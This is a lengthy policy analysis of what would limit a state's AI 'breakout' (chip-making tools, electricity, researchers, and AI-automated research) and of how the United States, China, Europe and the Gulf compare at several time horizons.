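A state's ability to add machines predicts its position after five or ten years better than its present chip output does. Suppose one state makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and cannot add any machines. A second makes half as many, but its own toolmakers allow it to expand output by 30% a year, the rate at which ASML plans to grow in 2027. The second state's yearly output overtakes the first's after 2.6 years, and its cumulative output does after 4.8 years. After ten years, the second state has made 24 million and the first 10 million.

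This result depends on the second state having capable toolmakers from the first day. If they need five years to start delivering, the second state has made only 7.7 million after ten years and is still behind. China is closer to this case for EUV, and perhaps somewhat better placed for immersion machines. Patel thinks China could overtake Western chip production if AI progress is slow, partly because it is building a complete supply chain in one country. But he warns that forecasts for 2035 have very large errors.

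Government policy is one source of these errors. IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop all sales of immersion machines to China, which would make Chinese toolmaking decisive much sooner. Looser controls would let China expand with imported machines and rely less on its own toolmakers. Dutch law and politics matter as much as American policy because ASML is a Dutch company.

AI could also make the historical comparisons misleading. ASML's 18 years included a lot of design, simulation and fault-finding, and capable AI systems might shorten all three. They would help less with polishing mirrors, running machines for months to see what breaks, or building clean rooms. If Patel is right that ASML's suppliers are short of specialists, AI might relieve that shortage, but a factory would still have to make the parts. A state with more AI computing would probably benefit most, so faster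 engineering might not help the state that is behind.

New chip designs might reduce the need for the most advanced plants. Patel's interviewer suggested that the world could make AI chips in its many 7-nanometre plants again, since Nvidia's Blackwell does only about three times as much arithmetic as the 7-nanometre A100 in the same number format. Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference, because large models run across many chips and lose time when data moves between them. In one comparison, Blackwell ran two Chinese models about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's previous generation, although both generations use nearly the same manufacturing process.

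This example partly supports the interviewer. Most of the twentyfold gain must have come from better design and networking, which do not need finer lithography. Some of those improvements would also work on 7-nanometre chips, so a state with only older machines could still get much more from each wafer. But its rivals could use the same ideas on denser chips, so better design would improve what the state could build but might not close the gap.

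## When does electricity become the limit?

Better chip design also reduces the electricity a state needs for a given amount of computing, which matters once it has more chips than it can power.

### Power per chip

Epoch AI estimates that the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger run on 170 megawatts of "IT power", the electricity that goes into the computers themselves. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts in August, or 0.85 kilowatts each. By late November it had grown by about a third, with the same power per H100-equivalent.

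Cooling and other equipment also need power. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts in total, an overhead of 30%. With this overhead included, one H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kilowatts on the Nvidia Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 and 2.7 kilowatts on the Huawei chips at Horinger.

These figures are uncertain, especially for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the chip count at Horinger could be less than half the central estimate. But server specifications give nearly the same result. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 72-chip rack draws 145. Dividing each system's power by the number of chips and their speed gives 1.9 kilowatts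 per H100-equivalent for Huawei and 0.8 for Nvidia, before cooling.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies that the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year. At Horinger, by contrast, Epoch AI expects the next building to use 135 megawatts for 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or 3.6 kilowatts each. Its Ascend 950DT chips have other strengths, such as memory, that H100-equivalents don't measure.

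### What share of national supply would a breakout need?

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Averaged over the year, that is about 1,210 gigawatts in China and 500 in the United States. The table shows how much of this average output a national effort would use with every chip running.

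| H100-equivalents running | United States, Blackwell chips | China, Ascend 910C chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.8 GW (0.5%) | 6.8 GW (0.6%) |
| 10 million | 11 GW (2%) | 27 GW (2%) |
| 40 million | 44 GW (9%) | 108 GW (9%) |
| 100 million | 110 GW (22%) | 270 GW (22%) |

The first row is about the size Epoch AI projected for the largest training run within two years, and the third represents roughly all the chips the United States will have at the end of 2026.

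The two countries' shares are almost equal because China generates 2.4 times as much electricity but its chips need 2.5 times as much per unit of computing. Comparisons of total generation therefore exaggerate China's advantage. China has power to spare mainly because it has so few chips. Even if its 3 million H100-equivalents were all as inefficient as those at Horinger, they would need only 8 gigawatts, or 0.7% of its supply.

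### New capacity in each country

China adds power far faster than the United States. Its generating capacity reached 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up 16.1% in a year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of about 540 gigawatts. The United States added 53 gigawatts, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American figure includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. Excluding those batteries, China added about 14 times as much as the United States.

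Most of the new capacity in both countries is solar and wind, which average far less than their rated output. China's State Council (2026) reports that solar and wind supplied 22% of the country's electricity in 2025, which works out at about 16% of their rated output. The 434 gigawatts China added would therefore average about 70 gigawatts. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew 6% to just over 1,500 gigawatts. That adds about 85 gigawatts, so China gained up to 150 gigawatts of steady supply in one year. If American solar and wind farms average a quarter of their rated output, the United States gained about 13 gigawatts.

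American AI data centres need more than that. Patel expects them to add 20 gigawatts of IT power in 2026, which comes to 26 with overhead. Developers plan to add 86 gigawatts of capacity to the American grid this year, but only 6.3 gigawatts of that is gas-fired, and the full 86 would supply about 20 gigawatts around the clock. Developers may also miss their target. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* counts 11.5 gigawatts of new solar by the end of June, against 43 planned for the year.

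China's expansion of generating capacity has slowed in 2026. Capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), about 270 gigawatts more than in December. But demand seems to have slowed even more. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Part of the drop is due to solar panels, which run for few hours and make up a growing share of capacity. Coal plants were probably idle more often too, because electricity output rose only 1.8% over the same months while capacity grew 10.9%.

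### How long does new power take?

The fastest way to power a data centre is to use a site that already has a large grid connection. The next fastest is to install gas turbines on or near the site. At Colossus 2, builders began clearing land at the end of February 2025 and had the first 239 megawatts of IT power running by late October, using turbines and batteries. They reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, less than 16 months after they started.

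Turbines are now hard to get. Elon Musk has said the wait for blades for one type of turbine runs past 2030. Patel replies that buyers have many alternatives, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines, piston engines like those in trucks, and fuel cells. His firm tracks 16 makers of gas-fired equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. He expects about half of the capacity data centres add by the end of the decade to bypass the grid.

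Batteries are also quick to install, and the one at Colossus 2 was in place within about seven months. But they discharge for only a few hours, so they mainly help by covering peaks in demand or storing solar power for the night.

Large gas plants take longer. Patel says Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, so a state that ordered one today would probably wait at least two years for delivery. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) reports that American developers were planning 51.6 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants at the start of 2025. Developers cancelled only 3% of them that year, but the turbine shortage could delay the rest.

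Transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. The two newest American nuclear reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took more than ten years to build. Chinese reactors usually take five to seven. New reactors could therefore help China somewhat in a five-year breakout if it had already started building them, but new American ones would matter only in a breakout of ten years or more.

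### Are chips or power scarcer in the United States?

Several American technology leaders say the United States could lose its AI lead for lack of electricity. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China and wants the US government to get power plants built faster. Musk calls electricity the main constraint on AI and predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. By contrast, Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and said that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

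TSMC's chief executive, however, says the bottleneck is wafers, and Patel argues that American companies can get enough power if they pay for it. Running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, and he estimates that doubling the price of electricity would add only ten cents. An H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so his estimate implies that electricity now costs about seven cents per kilowatt-hour, which is realistic for a large American buyer.

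Expensive generators make little difference here. Patel puts an efficient gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt and costlier alternatives at up to $3,500. Colossus 2 cost about $38,000 per kilowatt of IT power, so paying the higher price would add about 7% to the cost of such a site, allowing for overhead. A company that could get the chips would almost certainly pay that.

Companies' main complaint changed from power to chips between 2025 and 2026, which mostly supports Patel. CNAS notes that Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that chips had replaced power as their limit. The electricity shortage was real, but companies found ways around it within about two years.

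The change doesn't show that the United States has plenty of power. Power could become the tighter limit again if chip factories catch up with their orders. The two limits also affect each other. CNAS points out that a company expecting a power shortage orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build less capacity.

Workers may be harder to find than generators. Patel's interviewer noted that about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees that labour is a "humongous constraint". He expects companies to reduce the need for workers by having Asian factories assemble whole sections of a data centre, but a country under embargo might not be able to import them.

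The IEA's forecast falls between the two sides. In November 2026 it projected that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and that AI would account for three quarters of the increase. AI would then draw a little over 40 gigawatts more continuous power in 2030 than in 2025. But this year's chips alone would use about 27 gigawatts, assuming that the 35 million H100-equivalents are as efficient as Blackwells and draw 70% of full power on average. The IEA therefore expects a sharp slowdown. It attributes the slowdown to late grid connections and scarce power equipment, but also to shortages of memory and chip packaging.

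### What a government could do in an emergency

A government could override the permits and contracts that constrain companies. In a short breakout it would hardly need to, because the chips it redirects from other work already have power. Newly installed chips could use the power connections of ordinary data centres. Chinese data centres used about 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That is an average of 16 gigawatts, enough to run Huawei chips equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, or twice the AI computing capacity China will have at the end of 2026. However, many of those data centres lack the cooling that AI chips need.

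Rationing could free much more. If other American users cut their consumption by 5%, they would release about 25 gigawatts, enough for 23 million H100-equivalents. But the power would still have to reach the data centres, and savings spread across millions of homes would do little for a site whose local lines are full. Closing a smelter or large factory and taking over its connection would work better. Musk's company started in Memphis in an idle appliance factory. Patel thinks it chose the site partly for its grid power and nearby gas line.

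Backup generators could make room on the grid without cutting anyone off. Utilities keep spare plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Data centres could use those plants the rest of the year if they ran on their own generators or batteries during the peaks. Patel estimates that this would free 200 gigawatts, or 20% of the American grid's total capacity, but that capacity includes solar and wind that may not be producing. Taking 20% of average output gives a more cautious 100 gigawatts, enough to run about 90 million H100-equivalents. Patel concedes that the regulatory changes would be hard, but an emergency order could speed them up.

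The government could also waive permits. Colossus 2 gets much of its power from turbines across the state border in Mississippi, where approval may have been faster. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines had no permits. State regulators confirmed 46 temporary turbines, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects and counted 59 in satellite images from May. Colossus 2's operator replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A waiver would protect such a site from a court-ordered shutdown, although people nearby would have to breathe the exhaust.

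Even with waivers, a state still needs equipment such as transformers. Yew and Wen report that the United States imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. If the United States broke out of an agreement, China could stop selling it transformers, and replacing that supply would take much longer than issuing waivers.

### When power binds

Whether power limits the United States depends on how fast chip deliveries grow. It will receive about 27 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if it keeps its 78% share, and these need about 30 gigawatts. If deliveries grow by a factor $g$ each year and computing per watt improves by a factor $e$, the power that new chips need in year $t$ is

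$$P_t = 30 \times (g/e)^t \text{ gigawatts.}$$

The table assumes that efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year and that the breakout starts in January 2027 with open supply.

| Yearly growth in chip deliveries | New power needed within two years | New power needed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 GW | 61 GW |
| 1.5-fold | 67 GW | 185 GW |
| 2.5-fold, the recent trend | 150 GW | 1,170 GW |

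At its 2026 pace of about 26 gigawatts a year, the United States would add 52 gigawatts for AI in two years. That is enough if chip deliveries stay flat. If deliveries grow 1.5-fold, the country would also need some of the emergency measures. If they grow 2.5-fold, it would need nearly all the power Patel's method could free, even on the cautious estimate. TSMC expects the chip shortage to get worse in 2027, so chips will probably remain the tighter limit through most of a two-year breakout.

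Over five years, electricity could well become the limit. Suppose on-site generators supply 200 gigawatts, at the low end of Patel's "hundreds", and better use of the grid frees another 100. New chips would need more than that total if deliveries grew faster than about 1.7-fold a year. Deliveries have grown faster than that recently, but chipmakers would need many new plants to sustain that pace. If efficiency stopped improving, growth of only about 1.2-fold a year would exhaust the 300 gigawatts.

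In a ten-year breakout, the United States would have time to build transmission lines and even some reactors. Power would limit it only if it did not start them early or if chip output kept growing very fast. If the breakout lasts six months, or if an embargo cuts off most of its new chips for a breakout of any length, it already has the power for nearly all the chips it can get.

Electricity is unlikely to limit China at any of the four horizons. Under an embargo, Huawei's expected output of 1 million H100-equivalents a year would need 3 to 5 gigawatts of new supply each year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes up to 18 million in 2030. Even if each used the 3.6 kilowatts that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, plus overhead, they would need about 85 gigawatts, a little over half of the steady supply China added in 2025. With open supply, China would have more chips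 to run, but each imported Nvidia chip would need less than half as much power.

China can use its spare electricity to make up for some of its weakness in chips. SemiAnalysis argues that abundant power lets Huawei link many inefficient chips into one large system, a design that would be less attractive in a country short of electricity. But the spare electricity only helps China use the chips it has.

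## When do trained researchers become the limit?

A state also needs people who can turn chips and electricity into better AI, and training them takes longer than building a data centre. The scarcest are those who can lead the training of a frontier model. They choose which ideas to try, judge which will still work at a much larger scale, and find the fault when a training run goes wrong. Nobody has a reliable count, but a few hundred to a few thousand worldwide is a reasonable guess. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this group "relatively small" and suggests that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

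Analysts usually count the wider body of AI researchers by their conference papers. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's leading conferences, 2,152 first authors worked in China and 1,810 in the United States, according to figures from *The Economist* reproduced by the bank MUFG. No other country had more than 250. China has caught up fast. In a sample of authors from the 2019 conference, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones; by 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. But papers are a weak guide to who can run frontier training, because companies keep much of the necessary knowledge private.

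Chip and power engineers are a larger and more varied group, ranging from ordinary electricians to the few specialists at Zeiss who can make mirrors for EUV machines. National totals mean little here because a country can have plenty of engineers and still lack the few dozen who know how to fix a particular machine.

### Where top researchers trained and where they work

Many of the best researchers in the United States come from China, so a breakout by either country could change where they work. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 conference sample who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of about 2% a year.

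Ten people can still matter a great deal. Two of those who went to China founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, Kimi.

The United States seems to be keeping the researchers it has but attracting fewer new ones. Sheehan and Zhuang report that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China by 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that Chinese companies recruit at NeurIPS and that Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher, left for Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around him go back to China. His estimate is one person's impression, but it could be right for today's students even though few established researchers have left.

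In the 2019 sample, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 31% had one from the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that the two groups' combined share of top researchers at American institutions grew from 58% to 75% by 2022. If the Chinese share is still 27% and all of those researchers moved to China, the United States would lose 27% of its NeurIPS first authors and China would gain about 23%.

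A move on that scale is very unlikely, because most of these people have settled careers and Washington could try to stop those with sensitive knowledge from leaving. But the United States could do itself similar damage if it ran its own breakout as a secret project and refused clearance to anyone born in China.

An agreement could restrict such moves in advance. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes making it illegal to help with banned research anywhere in the world. It also proposes discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to states outside the agreement, and funding safer work for former AI developers so that they would cost more to hire away. It worries that even a few researchers who relocated could disproportionately help a programme outside the agreement.

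### How quickly a state can add researchers

Within six months, a state can only reassign researchers it already has. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors. If the government recruited the professors into a national project, it could almost double the number of people in this group doing industrial research. Some professors would refuse, and the rest would need time to learn the project's code and methods.

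Over two years, a state can also hire researchers from abroad and retrain software engineers, physicists and mathematicians. It gains new graduates too, but most will have started their degrees before the breakout.

Doctoral training is slower. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation, counts about 269,000 full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2023, including about 50,000 who started that year. The ratio implies that a student spends a little over five years in the programme. If a state broke out in January 2027 and expanded its doctoral programmes at once, the first extra students would start that autumn and graduate around the end of 2032, just after a five-year horizon ends. They would need several more years of practice to lead a frontier training run, so only a ten-year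 breakout would benefit much from them.

Enrolment in American graduate computing programmes fell 10.4% in the year to autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

The fall probably overstates the loss of future researchers. Across all subjects, master's enrolment fell 3.7% this year while doctoral enrolment barely changed. In science, engineering and health, NCSES figures for 2025 show that the number of full-time master's students on temporary visas fell by a quarter in one year, from 150,855 to 112,205, while total doctoral enrolment rose slightly. But 9.9% fewer students started full-time doctorates that year, so fewer will graduate from about 2030 onward.

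A 10% fall in new researchers would take a long time to matter. Suppose a country's new graduates add a tenth of its present research workforce each year, and no researchers leave. If the number of graduates drops by 10% from the fourth year of a breakout, the workforce would be about 1% smaller by the end of the fifth year than it would otherwise have been, and 3.5% smaller by the end of the tenth. Losing 3.5% of current researchers would cause the same percentage reduction immediately.

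### How researchers save chips

Researchers find better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $h$ years a state with $C$ chips can do what would have taken $C \times a^h$ chips at the start.

Estimates of $a$ vary widely. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year, possibly ten or more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6 when model size and the amount of data stay fixed.

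The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of ability falls. This is the rate for followers, who can copy published methods and probably learn from the outputs of stronger models. A state that broke out while everyone else had stopped would have less and less to copy as it approached the frontier.

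Progress may also be slower for a state that cannot add chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from growth in computing. Some newer algorithms have a larger advantage over old ones in bigger training runs, so as runs grow, the same algorithm can look better each year without any new discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing had not grown. For a China cut off from new chips, 3 is a safer estimate than 10, and even 3 may be too high.

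### When researchers matter more than chips

Researchers bind when one percent more of them would help more than one percent more chips. To find out when that happens, one needs to know how much each contributes to algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to

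$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the computing power available for research. One percent more researchers would speed up progress by 0.55%, and one percent more chips by 0.45%. But the extra chips also make the final training run 1% larger. Over $h$ years, one percent more researchers therefore adds $0.55\,h \ln a$ percent to what the state can achieve, and one percent more chips adds $1 + 0.45\,h \ln a$ percent. The two are equal when

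$$h = \frac{10}{\ln a}.$$

The table gives this horizon for several rates of progress. It also shows how long China's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents would take to match what the 40 million in the United States can do with today's algorithms.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for 3 million chips to do what 40 million can do today | Horizon at which researchers matter more than chips |
|---|---|---|
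| 1.6-fold | 5.5 years | 21 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 2.4 years |

If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would make up for China's entire chip shortage in less than two and a half years. China would then be where the United States is today, but the United States could have advanced too, through its own research and more chips. A rival that had stopped under an agreement would not have advanced, which is why Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research as well as chips to hold AI back for more than a few months.

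The numbers in the last column are much less certain than they look. If labour and computing were equally important, as Cotra (2026) assumes for simplicity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers would never overtake chips in this calculation. If the exponents were 0.65 and 0.35, researchers would overtake chips after three years instead of nine at a threefold rate. The calculation also assumes that a state can make up for a lack of researchers with chips. If it can't, a state with many chips and few researchers, as some Gulf states may become, could be short of researchers from the first month.

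Trained researchers are unlikely to be the limit within two years for a country with as many of them as the United States or China. They are a more plausible limit after five to ten years, when better algorithms have had time to accumulate. Cotra points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so a state has to keep adding research labour to maintain its pace. Over ten years, the number of researchers it trains may matter as much as the number it starts with.

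### What if AI does the research?

All of this assumes that people do the research, which may soon stop being true. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

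Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

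Doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra reasons that the computing used for training was growing at its usual rate, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now because the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough to double progress. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

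If AI can supply that much labour, a state can use chips in place of researchers. Barnett notes that a frontier model needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. If each copy used ten chips, China could run 3,000 copies on 1% of its chips, more copies than it has NeurIPS first authors. In the formula above, research labour would then grow with the number of chips, and 1% more chips would help more than 1% more people at every horizon. Doctoral enrolment and restrictions on researchers' travel would hardly matter.

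The 2027 date is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one version of their full model gives February 2027. But in August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's report. They don't yet know why their model was wrong, so the new dates could also be wrong by a year or more.

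An agreement might also prevent such AI from existing, since it would be the kind of slowdown that the forecast excludes. If it came into force before anyone had automated AI research, a state that broke out would first have to build such a system with human researchers. Their number and skill would matter most early in the breakout, and less once the system worked. If the agreement came later, states would have to delete or lock away the models, and a state that had secretly kept a copy could start its breakout without many researchers.

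Experiments would still need chips, however many AI researchers a state could run. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made its staff faster, and calculates that this expansion would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR disputes this, but on either view a state with few chips gains less from automated research in a breakout than a state with many, because chips supply the AI labour. If Tadepalli is right, chips also explain much of the speed-up through the experiments they make possible.

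Automated research would do least to replace the engineers who build and run plants. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but people would still have to do the manual work in plants and data centres until robots could. People learn much of this work on the job, so a state under embargo would lose the skills of foreign suppliers' technicians as well as the suppliers' machines. Over ten years, a shortage of these engineers is more likely to hold back a state than a shortage of AI researchers, if AI can do the researchers' work by then.

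## How do the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf rank at each horizon?

Europe and the Gulf have fewer chips and engineers than the United States or China, but both have large construction plans. Here, Europe means the European Union, the United Kingdom and Norway, and the Gulf means the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Counting Europe as one actor overstates its strength, because no European government could commandeer another's chips.

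### Europe

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share of world AI computing at roughly 5%, down from 6 to 7% in early 2025. Its list of European AI data centres, which includes British and Norwegian sites, adds up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is enough power for 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million if they are Blackwells. However, 5% of the roughly 55 million H100-equivalents that chip designers will have sold worldwide by then would be 2.8 million. This report uses a working figure of 2 million, between these estimates, which gives Europe two thirds of China's stock and a twentieth of America's.

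Many of the chips in Europe belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes what a country's own firms do from what happens on its territory, and stresses that neither gives its government control. A European state could seize an American data centre, but the owner could withdraw its engineers and software support.

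Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts in Europe by 2031, with 37% of it in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany. Europe's share of the world total would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5%, because other regions are building too. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of their announced projects.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed supporting up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all the chips were Blackwells, which equal about 2.5 H100s apiece, the five sites would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total. The United States received that many every two and a half weeks in 2026.

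Slow grid connections delay new sites. Europe 2031 estimates that even if Europe had decided in 2026 to aim for 15% of world computing, most of the extra capacity would have opened in 2030 or 2031. It suggests using old industrial sites in Germany and Poland, some of which already have gigawatt-scale connections.

Electricity prices are a smaller problem. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Existing data centres would keep running because electricity is a small part of their costs. But companies might cancel some planned sites if higher power prices raised their total costs by 10 or 20%.

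Europe has many AI researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the researchers are spread across countries. No European country had more than 250 first authors at NeurIPS 2025. European projects also have less experience with very large models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the compute behind the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

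Europe's strongest asset is ASML. If it stopped shipping EUV machines in January 2027, chipmakers would have about 340 at the end of 2030 instead of 755. At the machine speed Patel assumes, that would cut the ceiling on world chip output from 220 gigawatts a year to 100. A cutoff would do almost nothing against a six-month breakout, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they had. It also would not quickly give Europe its own chips, because Europe would still have to build the plants. The Dutch government, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports, so the rest of Europe would have to persuade it to stop them.

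### The Gulf

Announced projects in the Gulf are many times larger than what is running there. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-owned AI company, Humain. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, reports that Humain is targeting 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and that plans across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar total 8 to 10 gigawatts.

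The first orders of chips are much smaller than the planned sites could run. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, reports about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwells (equal to 250,000 H100s) for the first phase of Stargate UAE and 18,000 (45,000 H100s) for Humain. A full gigawatt could run about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and Humain's chips would use only a tenth of the power of its planned 500-megawatt cluster. The Gulf is therefore short of chips rather than power.

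Washington decides how many chips reach the Gulf. Under a preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, the UAE could import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, but American firms would run four fifths of them. He expects the licences to require usage logs, allow American inspections and ban Chinese technology and staff. In October 2025 Washington had still not approved the chips for Stargate UAE. The following month the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or 175,000 H100-equivalents in total.

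Stargate UAE was still under construction in April 2026. Nobody publishes a count of the chips running in the two countries, but 200,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 is a reasonable guess. That would be a tenth to a quarter of Europe's stock.

Cheap energy is the usual argument for building in the Gulf, but Epoch AI cites a researcher at GovAI, a British institute, who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Soliman calls Gulf energy the cheapest and most abundant on the planet but offers no price comparison, so his claim is weaker. The GovAI researcher also points to a limited local workforce. Neither Gulf state makes advanced chips.

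The war in Iran has made the region riskier. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Soliman argues that the plans will survive because governments are paying for them and can wait decades for a return. He also says Gulf defences stopped about 93% of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95% of its drones. But by his figures about 400 still got through, and a campus of several gigawatts is a large target that cannot be moved.

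Epoch AI is more concerned about Gulf funding for AI. Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion, and a long disruption of oil exports would leave less money for new ones. The Epoch AI writer doubted that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because its economies produce only about 2% of world output.

### The ranking that puts the UAE second

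*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely copied list from TRG Datacenters, gives a very different picture. It credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, and it places China seventh with 400,000, behind India. Voronoi repeated the figures and added that the top ten countries' systems would need about 55 gigawatts, although the world had only about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026.

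The UAE figure cannot describe installed chips, because it is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire world, which was 20 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. TRG also says that the UAE has 188,000 AI chips. To reach the UAE figure, each chip would have to do the work of 123 H100s, but a Blackwell does the work of 2.5.

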